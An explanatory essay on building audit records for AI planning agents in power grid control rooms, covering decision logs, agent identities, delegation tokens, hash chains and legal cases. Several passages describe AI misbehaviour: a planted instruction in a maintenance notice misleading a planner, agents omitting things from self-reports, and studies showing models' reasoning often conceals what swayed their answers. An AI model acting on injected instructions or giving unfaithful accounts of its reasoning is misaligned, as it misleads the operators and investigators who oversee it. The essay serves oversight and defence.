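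These arrangements work best when one party is in charge at a time and a physical or digital event marks the change. A takeover request or a relay signal leaves a record, so investigators don't have to rely on anyone's memory. Exclusive control also makes it easier to work out what would have happened otherwise. If a driver was reading while the car steered, investigators only have to determine whether the driver should have taken over and could have done so in time, not how much the driver influenced the steering.

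A control room has some situations like this and many that are different.

| Arrangement | Definite handover? | What a handover recorder would show |
|---|---|---|
| A relay disconnects a line | Yes, its signal to the breaker | The relay acted |
| AI adjusts settings within limits, as in Google's cooling system | Yes, when staff switch it on or off | The period in which the software chose the settings |
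| An AI agent works on a fault and an operator takes over | Yes, the takeover | Who acted before and after, but not how the agent had changed the problem |
| GridOptions proposes plans and an operator chooses | No | The operator in control all day |
| A forecast influences an operator's plans | No | The operator in control all day |

The last two rows are difficult because the record would correctly show who had authority but would not separate the human's contribution from the tool's. The tool can have influence without taking control, so storing the times more precisely would not help.

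Cars have the same problem when driver and machine share a task. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems, which help steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. An engineer could measure how much force the driver and the system each applied to the wheel, but if the driver applied none, the measurement would not show whether the driver was satisfied with the car's course or asleep.

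Adopting a precedence rule like the one for TCAS to avoid the problem would be a mistake for most advisory tools. TCAS deals with one danger, gives simple instructions and has authority for less than a minute or so. A switching tool chooses among many plans and relies on forecasts that may be wrong, while the operator may know about a repair crew or a failing generator. If the operator had to obey, the tool would in effect have direct control, and the operator would add delay but no judgement. Precedence makes more sense for narrow emergencies that leave no time to compare plans, and relays already handle many of those.

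Even when control clearly passes to a machine, investigators can miss the causes of an accident if they look only at what happened afterwards. Authority over the Tupolev passed to TCAS just over half a minute before the collision. FlightGlobal reports that the investigators looked much further back and criticised Skyguide more broadly than any other party, including for its controller training and safety management. If they had examined only that last half-minute, they would have blamed the crew for disobeying TCAS and missed the broken telephone line and the late instruction.

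## Building a record of who decided what

When an operator follows a tool's advice, a recorder that logs only who was in control will show a human decision. To separate the tool's contribution from the operator's, a control room also has to record what the tool proposed and what the operator did with it. A decision record is a log entry that does this for a single decision, stating the inputs, recommendation, approval, action and identities behind it.

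Specialists in AI agents use the term auditability for the wider aim, which is that authorised people should be able to reconstruct and check what an agent decided and did, while it works and afterwards. The agent's developer has to build in the logging, and the company that uses the agent has to configure and protect the logs. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their logs consistent.

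### A complete record for line B

The table shows a completed record for the decision to open line B on a hot, still afternoon, when the operator had four minutes to choose. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 18 July 2028. Plans shown 14:46:02; decision 14:49:48; last time to decide 14:50:00 | To put events in order and see how long the operator had |
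| Inputs | Grid snapshot from 14:45:00; morning weather forecast; missing wind reading near line C, replaced with the seasonal average | To rerun the tool, and to tell bad data from a bad model |
| Model version and settings | Planner 3.2.1; random seed 7719; limits file 88; at most three switching actions | The supplier may have updated the model since, and people chose the settings |
| Options | Shown: P1, open line B; P2, split the busbars at substation East. Removed: 41 plans, including a cut in a power station's output, which would have taken an hour | To see what the software ruled out before the operator looked |
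| Recommendation | P1, with line C predicted to reach 91% of its limit | To compare the advice with the decision and the prediction with the result |
| AI identity | ai-planner-02, which has no permission to operate breakers | To tell the AI's actions from those of people and ordinary software |
| Delegation chain | Operator 0417 → ai-planner-02 (plans for the eastern region, until 18:00) → ai-simulator-05 (reads this snapshot only, until 14:55) | To see whose authority each agent used, and its limits |
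| Approval tier and approver | Named approval, required for every line opening; operator 0417 | To know who is accountable, and whether a person or a program approved |
| What the approver saw | P1 for 3 min 5 s; P2 for 22 s; alarm list for 19 s; one simulation of P1 from the same snapshot; warning about the wind reading not opened | To judge whether the operator could have found the error |
| Operator's own plan | None; company rules waive it in the last 15 minutes | The best evidence of what the operator would have done without the tool |
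| Decision and reason | P1 accepted unchanged: "Simulation within limits" | To see any changes the operator made, and why |
| Action | Command sent from operator 0417's account at 14:49:52; breaker open at 14:50:01 | To match the decision with the control system's log and the substation's recorders |
| Result | Line A stayed within its limit; line C failed at 15:30:07. Added at 15:42 as a linked entry | To check the prediction and find the decisions that came before a failure |

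Most control rooms today would have only the "Action" row. With the full record, an investigator could enter the correct wind reading, rerun the same version of the planner with the same settings, and see whether it still recommended P1. If it switched to P2, the seasonal average had led to the original recommendation. The record also shows that the operator's check failed because the simulation started from the same snapshot and so contained the same wrong reading. A log of commands would leave out both whoever designed the screen with the warning behind a click and the company's managers, who had waived the independent plan.

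Rerunning the tool will not always reproduce its original answer. CISA points out that engineers usually build some randomness into language models. A company using such a model therefore has to save the original answer. It may also be unable to rerun a model that the supplier hosts and has since replaced. The record can also include the tool's explanation of its recommendation, although this may not describe how the model reached it.

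Short times on screen are stronger evidence than long ones. An operator who approves a plan two seconds after it appears almost certainly didn't check it, but an operator who keeps it open for three minutes may have spent that time on the telephone. Short times are most useful across many decisions. If half of a control room's approvals take under five seconds, the company has learned something about its procedures without judging any one operator.

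Some of these data already exist. GridOptions saves its plans to a database, and substations have event recorders. Companies would mostly have to add the rows about the operator. CISA's example of an audit trail mentions timestamps, inputs and outputs. Those suit the tool in the example, which predicts when equipment will need maintenance and can't change anything, but an investigator of the line B decision would learn nothing about the approval from them.

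### An identity for the AI

CISA and its partner agencies advise companies to set up their logs so that the AI's identity is distinct from any typical user or machine identifier. They don't explain why, but there are good reasons to distinguish the AI from both users and other machines.

An AI and a person need separate identities because, if they share an account, its log can't show which of them chose a command. This problem came up in the dispute over Amazon's coding agent.

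An AI system needs a different identity from ordinary software because the two fail differently. Control systems already have accounts for conventional programs, such as a script that starts a backup pump when pressure falls below a fixed level. An engineer can read the script and say exactly what it will do. If a learned model uses the same account, the engineer has to find out which commands came from the script before explaining any of them. Separate accounts also let the company withdraw the AI's permissions in an emergency without stopping the pump script or locking out the operator.

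*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that machine identities, which include service accounts, access tokens and agents, outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. A new agent can easily get lost among them, so a company needs a list of which identities belong to AI and which person is responsible for each.

A name in a log reliably identifies an agent only if the agent can prove that the name is its own, usually with a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent signs each request with a private key, and the receiving system checks the signature with the matching public key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its web requests so that websites can verify where they came from, and Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the environment it runs in so that stolen credentials won't work elsewhere.

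The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists candidates including SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities, and OAuth, which lets a program act for someone within set limits. Developers have used both for ordinary software for years, but it is less clear whether they are enough for agents. The paper consists largely of questions, including how a company can give an agent the fewest possible permissions when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do, and how to connect an agent's identity with that of the person who approves its actions.

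Another of its questions is whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task. In a control room, a permanent identity lets the company compare the planner's advice over several years, while a temporary one limits the damage if somebody steals the key. A decision record could store both the planner's permanent name and a separate number for each run.

NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the paper. The announcement described the demonstration project as still planned. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence" and means AI), offers a summary of the comments and invites more.

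Even if finished, the project might not help grid companies much. Its suggested uses are office work, security analysis and software development. The last would cover an agent like Amazon's, but none involves a control room. Booth and colleagues also leave out agents from untrusted outside sources, so the project may do little for cases where agents from two different companies react to each other on the same grid.

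### When one agent calls another

In the record for line B, the operator used a planning agent, which then called a simulation agent. The delegation chain is the sequence of authorisations by which the operator's authority reached the second agent. Control software could record it as follows:

1. When the operator starts the planner, the company's identity system issues a token, a signed digital permit. It names the operator and the planner, and allows the planner to read grid data and propose plans for the eastern region until 18:00.
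2. The planner needs a simulation, so it asks the identity system for a token for the simulation agent.
3. The identity system checks that the planner is asking for nothing beyond its own permissions. It then issues a token that names all three parties and allows the simulation agent to read one snapshot until 14:55.
4. The simulation agent presents this token to the simulation program, which checks it and logs the request with the whole chain.
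5. If the simulation agent tries to open a breaker, the control system refuses and logs the refusal.

Authority can only shrink as it passes down such a chain. It would be easier for the planner to hand over its own token, and the simulation would run just as well. But the agent running it would have far more authority than it needed, and the log would attribute its work to the planner. Kurtz and Krawiecka write that agents do pass credentials along this way and that companies rarely verify the links between agents cryptographically. They describe a model called ARIA, which records each delegation between agents as a separate, verifiable relationship.

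*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes five layers of authority: the person, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any agents it calls, and the tools that carry out the work. The organisation is easy to overlook because it isn't present when the operator presses a button. But operator 0417 can't pass on authority that the company never gave, so the record should also identify the company rule that allowed the planner to run.

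A delegation chain shows who had authority, but an agent can stay within its permissions and still follow someone else's instructions. Suppose an attacker inserts an instruction into a maintenance notice, telling the planner to treat line C as stronger than it is. The planner reads the notice and makes a bad recommendation, even though every token is valid. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend keeping a second map that traces where each piece of information came from. In the line B record, the "Inputs" row would list the notice and its origin, and an investigator could rerun the planner without the notice.

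Checking each step separately can also miss harm caused by several steps together. An agent allowed to open any single line could open five, one after another, and cut off a town, even though each action was permitted. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such combined effects among the main unsolved problems. A company can at least link all of an agent's steps to one task number and keep a running total, such as the number of lines now open. Anyone reading the log could then see that the fifth opening followed four others, and the control system could stop the agent after the second.

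Surapani and colleagues consider it necessary that people can trace an action to a person, limit it to what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. Few documented deployments meet all three conditions. The components are widely used, but most complete chains from an operator to a tool are still only designs.

### How approval tiers enter the log

A control room can't require the same approval for every step, so the record has to show which level of approval applied and why. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed scheme for agents that help banks deal with security incidents. The last column of the table adds possible equivalents on a power grid.

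| Tier | Actions in the banking design | What the agent needs before it proceeds | Possible grid equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looking up information, sorting alerts and other reversible support work | Nothing | Running a simulation |
| 2 | Medium-impact or less certain actions, reversible containment, drafting a notice to a regulator | An analyst's countersignature | Drafting a warning to a neighbouring grid company |
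| 3 | High-severity actions, or ones that are hard to reverse or affect customers | Explicit approval from a named person, with a recorded justification | Opening a line |

In one example, an agent examines an email, apparently from a client, asking for a transfer of €184,000. The agent concludes that somebody is impersonating the client, with a confidence of 0.71, and rates the severity as medium. This puts the case in tier 2, so the work stops until an analyst countersigns. The agent's report lists the evidence, the searches, the tools it used and the model version. The log also contains the human decision and the reason for choosing that tier. Nobody can edit an entry, so a correction becomes a new entry that refers to the old one. The company added the failure of line C to the line B record in the same way.

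The main agent chooses the tier itself, partly based on its own confidence. This is a serious weakness, because an overconfident agent will send too few cases to people, as the neural network in the chest X-ray study did. The log would reveal the mistake only afterwards. A grid company would do better to set the tier with a fixed rule outside the agent, such as requiring named approval for every line opening. The agent could then ask for more scrutiny than the rule requires, but not less.

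The scheme also has no field for what the analyst looked at or for how long, so a hasty countersignature would look the same in its log as a careful one.

Fatouros and colleagues have not yet tested their design. They plan to run it on a single workstation with synthetic incidents, and they have published their targets in advance, which is good practice. One target is to find the cause of a failed task from the log in under five minutes.

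*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a framework, developed at IBM, that lets the reviewer approve, modify or deny an action and logs the choice cryptographically. A control room that recorded modifications would have evidence of operators contributing something of their own, which a log of only approvals and refusals can't provide. The framework also tracks how often reviewers overrule the agent. A company could use the same records to calculate the human share in Douer and Meyer's model.

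It also matters which software writes the log, because an agent that reports on itself can leave things out, through a fault or because an attacker has taken it over. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a separate layer of software that passes messages between agents, tools and people, enforces the rules and writes the audit entries as it does so. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype of selected parts of the design, including human oversight, which goes beyond a proposal but falls short of use in a working plant. In a control room, such a layer would sit between the planner and the control system and record every request, whatever the planner reported. It would not record the planner's internal reasoning behind those requests.

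### Making later changes detectable

A rule against editing the log stops most staff, but an administrator with access to the underlying files may still bypass it. A tamper-evident log lets others detect such edits. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length (32 bytes for the common function SHA-256). Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second record with the same hash.

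A hash chain links each record to all the earlier ones. If r(i) is record number *i* and h(i) is its entry in the chain, then

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

The company combines an agreed starting value, h(0), with the first record to get h(1). It then combines h(1) with the second record to get h(2), and so on.

Suppose the line B decision is record 48,213, and an administrator later changes the operator's recorded viewing time for P1 from three minutes to ten. The hash of record 48,213 changes, which changes the hash of record 48,214, and so on to the end of the chain. Anyone who has the original final hash can recalculate the chain and see that the final hash no longer matches. Deleting a record or swapping two has the same effect.

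The administrator can respond by recalculating every hash from record 48,213 onwards, which takes a computer seconds at most and makes the altered chain consistent. The company therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to an outsider, such as a regulator or a neighbouring grid company. The outsider can't read the records from this 32-byte hash, but the altered chain will end in a different hash from the one the outsider holds.

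The more often the company lodges a hash, the less time it has to rewrite a record undetected. If it lodges one every hour, the record of the 14:50 decision is fixed at 15:00, half an hour before line C fails and gives anyone a reason to change it. If it lodges one only at midnight, its staff have more than eight hours after the failure to alter the record undetected.

A simple hash chain is inconvenient when an investigator needs only one record. To connect record 48,213 to a hash lodged much later, the investigator has to work through every record in between, some of which may be confidential. A Merkle tree avoids this. The company hashes each record, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until a single hash, the root, remains, which it lodges with the outsider.

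With four records whose hashes are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the root is

H(H(*a*, *b*), H(*c*, *d*))

To prove that the third record is in the log, the company supplies the record, *d* and H(*a*, *b*). The investigator hashes the record to get *c*, combines it with *d*, combines the result with H(*a*, *b*), and checks that this matches the lodged root. Each additional level doubles the number of records but adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is just over a million, proving that one record is among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A court could check the line B record without seeing any other decision.

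This technique has been used on a large scale for years. Public logs of the certificates that identify websites are Merkle trees, and Google's Chrome browser has required new certificates to appear in them since 2018. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach tested a tree-based log on 80 million computer events. A proof that one event was in the log took 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware produced the digital signatures. The delay would be negligible for a control room that makes a switching decision every few minutes.

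The stored inputs would take up much more space than their hashes at any realistic snapshot size. Assuming a tool takes a 20-megabyte snapshot of the grid every five minutes, the snapshots come to about 2.1 terabytes a year and their hashes to little more than 3 megabytes. Fatouros and colleagues recommend that records refer to sensitive evidence where possible instead of copying it, which also saves space. The company then has to keep each snapshot for as long as the record that refers to it. The record should include the snapshot's hash, or somebody could replace the snapshot without touching the log.

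Neither a hash chain nor a Merkle tree can guarantee that a record was true when the company made it. If a colleague was sitting at operator 0417's desk, the log will preserve the wrong name. They also can't reveal an event that no software recorded, although gaps in a series that should have an entry every five minutes would look suspicious. Detecting a deletion doesn't restore the record, so the company needs a copy somewhere that the same administrator can't reach.

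A dishonest company could also keep two versions of its log and give each of two outsiders the hash of a different version. The outsiders would find out if they compared hashes. For records that may matter decades later, the company will need to apply newer hash functions before the old ones become unsafe.

### What European law and the standards require

Three articles of the EU AI Act cover logs. They will apply to infrastructure from 2 December 2027, as will the Act's other duties for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, track how the product performs after sale, and monitor its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless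 other laws provide otherwise. Article 26 requires the same of deployers for the logs they control.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could be too short. Under the new Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A supplier that deleted its logs after seven months might have complied with the AI Act but have no evidence to rebut a presumption that its tool was defective.

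The Act also has few rules on recording who was involved. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified the results. A grid company could therefore comply with a log that contains the planner's inputs and recommendations but not the name of the operator who approved them.

CEN's draft European standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), will explain how to meet these duties. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose. Both checks concern the product, so in the line B case the planner could pass them without anyone learning whether its recommendation changed the operator's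 mind.

Other parts of the draft are more helpful. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen, so a company could reasonably log an operator's failure to answer an alarm. The engineering association VDE notes that the draft covers changes in users and surroundings as well as in the system itself. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, logs must last until somebody can identify and attribute the harm, which may be much longer than six months. However, the draft counts disruption of critical infrastructure as harm only if it could injure people, damage their health or interfere with their fundamental rights, so a factory's lost production would not be enough.

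The draft international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets out common logging capabilities and requirements. It also includes an information model, a shared description of the data that log entries contain. Companies that adopted this information model could compare their logs much more easily after a failure that involved several of them.

Neither standard was finished in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and the European standard had gone out for comment, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, also lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final European draft. European publication is planned for May and June 2027, about six months before the duties begin. The standards are voluntary, but once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a product that follows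 it is presumed to meet the parts of the Act the standard covers. Suppliers therefore have a strong reason to log what the standard requires but less reason to log anything more.

CISA and its partners also warn that current AI standards are mostly designed for office IT. The European draft isn't written for any particular sector, so it can't be expected to specify fields for breaker times, decision deadlines or the plans that a filter removed. An infrastructure company that wants those fields will probably have to write them into its contract with the supplier. It should do so before installing the tool, because nobody can add them to the record of a decision already made.

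## What the records leave unanswered

A decision record can mislead an investigator even when the supplier and the infrastructure company agree on every field in it. One of the worst examples comes from ordinary accounting software that contained no AI.

### A person's name on somebody else's action

The British Post Office introduced a computer system called Horizon in its branches in 2000. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches under contract, were responsible for their accounts. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office blamed them and prosecuted hundreds. Fujitsu, which operated the system, could also change the accounts remotely.

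Mr Justice Fraser's High Court ruling, *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete transaction data in a branch's Horizon accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. The Post Office could also insert transactions, but only if one of its employees was physically in the branch.

In the original version of Horizon, which ran until 2010, messaging software labelled each inserted transaction with a counter number and the identity of whoever was logged on at that counter. If the subpostmaster was logged on, the transaction appeared under the subpostmaster's name. Fujitsu's chief architect for the system first told the court that insertions always carried a counter number above 32, which no real counter had, so anyone could recognise them. He had to correct this after learning in 2019, only weeks before the trial, that staff could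 use the number of a real counter.

Fujitsu's staff often marked their insertions, for instance by writing counter 11 when correcting counter 1. Some insertions also identified the person who made them, but only in the raw audit data. The standard extracts left this out, and subpostmasters could see neither the raw data nor the extracts.

Nobody could say how often Fujitsu had changed a branch's accounts. Fujitsu kept no logs of its most privileged users before 2009, and until July 2015 it recorded only when they logged on and off. Staff used one especially powerful role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, roughly once every working day. This figure doesn't measure how many accounts were altered, though Fraser found that such access had sometimes affected branch accounts.

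Horizon could also record its own actions under a person's name. On 4 October 2012 a customer at the Lepton branch paid a telephone bill of £76.09. The Post Office's data attributed a reversal of the payment to the postmaster, and the branch had to make up the difference. He denied reversing it and brought in a forensic accountant. Helen Rose (2013), in the draft report *Horizon data*, traced the reversal to Horizon, which had generated it automatically while recovering from a failure.

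The data had also convinced Rose, a fraud analyst at the Post Office. She wrote in an email that she had been confident the branch had made the reversal. She still believed that Horizon had worked as it should, but she worried that the Post Office used the standard extracts in court, where they might not give "a true picture" unless somebody knew which further logs to request. She recommended that every reversal made by the system be clearly identifiable. A Fujitsu engineer told her that adding a column to the extract would be relatively simple.

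CISA's advice to give AI its own identity in the logs addresses the same fault, but the Lepton case shows that the identity must also appear in any summary that a manager or a court will read. A supplier's engineers also need their own identities, and the control system should refuse any command they send under an operator's name. Tamper-evident storage would not have helped, because the name was already wrong when it was recorded.

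Operators could catch some of these errors if, at the end of each shift, the company showed them every command entered under their name and let them dispute any of them. The Post Office's Horizon system had no button for disputing an entry, and its chief architect said the Post Office had specifically decided against one.

### The presumption that the computer was right

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. If prosecutors charged an operator over the opening of line B, they could rely on the control system's log without first proving that it was reliable. The operator would have to find evidence of a fault in somebody else's system.

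The law was stricter until 1999, when Parliament repealed section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. That section required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been operating properly, and that any faults had not affected the output. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to restore the section but withdrew it after the debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

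The government has looked for a narrower change. It worries that making prosecutors prove every device works would slow cases, since so many now involve text messages and other digital material. By March, a peer who had met the minister had the impression that she preferred to act through the rules of criminal procedure. Other peers complained that this would leave the presumption in place, and Baroness Kidron called it a "quick fix". The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included rules to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting computer evidence. Better compliance would help defendants somewhat but would not require prosecutors to prove that a log was reliable.

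American federal courts have considered a different approach in proposed Rule 707, which would require some machine output offered without an expert witness to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony (Evidence Rules Committee, 2025). The rule would apply to output that would count as expert opinion if it came from a person, and would exempt simple scientific instruments. It might well cover a planner's prediction that line C would reach 91 per cent of its limit, but probably not a plain entry that operator 0417 sent a command at 14:49:52, even though an entry of that kind caused the harm at Lepton.

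### When the company under scrutiny holds the data

Baroness Kidron also asked how people could dispute computer evidence without proper access to the system that produced it. Subpostmasters could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60, and could print them only on till rolls. Only the audit data showed which keys someone had pressed in the branch. The Post Office itself had to request that data from Fujitsu, which had a scale of charges for it.

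A crash in Florida led to a dispute over similar evidence. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

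Angulo and Benavides's family sued. They wanted the detailed data the car had recorded around the collision, but Tesla told them it did not have the data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the plaintiffs then hired a hacker, who recovered the data from a chip in the wrecked car. Tesla later said in court that a copy had been on its servers all along. It denied hiding the data and said its failure to produce it was a mistake. The recovered data became important evidence about the last seconds before the crash.

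In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and the driver 67 per cent. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, partly because he had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The crash data could help establish what the car had detected and how McGee had used the accelerator. But no sensor measures how far a driver is relying on Autopilot when he looks away from the road, so the jury had to judge that for itself.

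Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The Chamber and the Washington Legal Foundation both filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. The foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company should not be punished when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment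 or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

Whether Tesla's failure to produce the data was an honest mistake matters for judging Tesla, but much less for designing a better arrangement. Either way, a company has little incentive to search its own servers well for evidence against itself. Amazon's edited briefing document raised a similar but milder doubt.

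The plaintiffs in Florida at least had a wreck with a chip that could be recovered. If a grid company's planning tool runs in its supplier's cloud, there is no chip to recover, and the supplier could delete the only copy of the inputs during routine cleanup. The inputs could not be restored from a hash filed with a regulator.

A better remedy is to send a full copy of the records to an independent custodian automatically. The contract could require both companies' systems to send the previous 24 hours of records within an hour of any line failure, before anyone knows whose case they will harm. Encryption could prevent the custodian from reading them without permission from a court or regulator. The supplier should also have to list every kind of data its product creates. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, but the claimant has to know roughly what to ask for, which was Rose's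 problem with the Horizon logs.

### Explanations that omit what changed the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an investigator might expect to learn from it why an agent acted. Researchers test whether the reasoning includes what influenced the answer by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

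*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether models' reasoning mentioned hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25 per cent of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent, so someone reading the reasoning would have missed the deciding factor in most cases. Both models are now well out of date.

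*Lie to Me* (2026) measured the reasoning and the final answer separately, and for some models the difference was enormous.

| Model | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint | Final answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These three were the extreme cases, and results varied a good deal between models. The two studies used different models and tests, so their figures can't show that models have become more candid since 2025. The figures are still a good argument for companies to save the full reasoning. An operator's screen will usually show only the final answer, and if the decision record copies the screen, it may omit the sentence an investigator needs. Some suppliers don't release the full reasoning, so access to it is another item for the contract.

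Models were less likely to acknowledge a hint that applied social pressure, such as somebody's stated opinion, than one that involved breaking a rule. In a control room, an agent might therefore read an engineer's note saying that line B is usually the best one to open, act on it, and not mention it when explaining the decision.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful. For example, an agent might accurately describe how it compared the loads on two lines but not mention the note that made it look at line B first. The paper also points out that a model may mention a hint only while checking its finished answer, when the hint no longer matters. Whether the hint appears in the text is therefore not a reliable test of whether the explanation is faithful. The experiments used small models, with no more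 than eight billion parameters, so they are limited evidence about the agents companies now use. The distinction between incomplete and false explanations is still sound, but an incomplete explanation is a serious problem for an investigator.

Rerunning the model is more informative than reading its explanation. *Thought Branches* (2025) restarts a model's reasoning many times from different points to find where a hint begins to shift the answers. It finds that a hint the model never mentions can have a subtle influence that accumulates as the model reasons, so there may be no single sentence where the reasoning goes wrong.

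Suppose an investigator runs a language-model planner 100 times with the wrong wind reading from the line B case and 100 times with the correct one. The planner recommends opening line B in 80 runs with the wrong reading and 30 with the correct one. The error made that recommendation more likely, but the investigator wants to know whether the planner would have made it that afternoon anyway. The planner would have recommended line B anyway in at most 30 of the 80 runs, so at least 50 of those recommendations depended on the error. At most 70 can have depended on it, because the planner chose something else in only 70 of the runs with the correct reading. The probability that the error was necessary for the original recommendation is therefore between 62.5 and 87.5 per cent.

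More runs would make the 80 and the 30 more precise but would not close that gap. A saved random seed might close it, if the investigator could use it to repeat the original run with only the wind reading changed. Companies should insist on saving the seed where the software allows. A tool like GridOptions, which finds its plans by calculation, is much easier to examine this way than a language model on a supplier's servers.

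### What the operator would have done

Investigators cannot replay an operator's decision as they might rerun a model with the same random seed. The log records the operator's approval, but programmers approve AI proposals at high rates, which is a reason not to assume that the operator judged the proposal before approving it.

A company could replay the case by giving the 14:45 snapshot, including the wrong wind reading, to ten operators who were off duty that day, with the same four minutes to decide but without the tool's plans. If seven of them open line B, that suggests the tool may not have mattered much, but with only ten people the true proportion of operators who would do so could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent. If another ten operators see the tool's advice and nine open line B, the difference between the groups could easily be chance.

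The volunteers must also not know how the afternoon ended. In a small company everyone will have heard about the blackout, and few will choose the plan that caused it. Replaying ordinary decisions every month would avoid this, because most of them led to nothing, and would gradually produce enough cases to be useful. The results would still describe operators in general, and the one on duty may have been better or worse than the others. All of the operators may also have picked up their habits from the tool.

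Inserting test cases into an operator's work gives evidence of how often that operator catches bad recommendations. Airport security software does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and telling screeners afterwards whether they caught them. A company could insert recommendations it knows are bad into live work as well as exercises, with the control system set to block any that the operator approves. An operator who rejects 18 of 20 bad plans probably has a true detection rate between 68 and 99 per cent. That is decent evidence that the operator usually checks, and it would help an operator who is being blamed for one bad approval.

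An operator working on a test's false problem has less time for a real one, and staff who expect traps may reject good advice. Frequent tests would also make people more alert than usual, so the results would make the company look better than it is. It is safest to begin in a simulator and move to the live control room only when an operator has time for the interruption. Even a perfect score would not prove that the operator checked the plan at 14:49 on 18 July.

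### The cost of recording more

Most of this evidence comes from watching people at work. A record of how long an operator looked at each plan helps an investigator after a blackout, but a manager can also use it to rank staff during normal operations. Operators who know this will adapt, perhaps by leaving every plan open for three minutes and clicking on every warning without reading it, which would make the data worthless as well as intrusive.

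Aviation has faced this conflict over cockpit voice recordings, and international rules restrict their use outside accident investigations. Control rooms could adopt a similar rule. The company would see only average viewing times for each shift team, and individual figures would stay sealed unless a serious incident occurred. Eye tracking or continuous video would add a little more evidence about attention but intrude much more on privacy, so it seems hard to justify for routine switching.

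The records are also valuable to an attacker. A detailed snapshot of the grid shows which lines are close to their limits, and an agent's log may include passwords or customers' details from files it has read. Storing sensitive inputs separately and recording everyone who opens them reduces the risk. But operators should always have access to the entries under their own names, because subpostmasters could not see the data that might have cleared them.

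A tool that gives advice every five minutes produces 105,120 records a year. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take 17,520 hours, the work of about ten full-time staff. Checking a random sample takes far less time. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen approvals and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of all approvals have a fault they would recognise. After a failure, they would still need to read every record from the hours before it.

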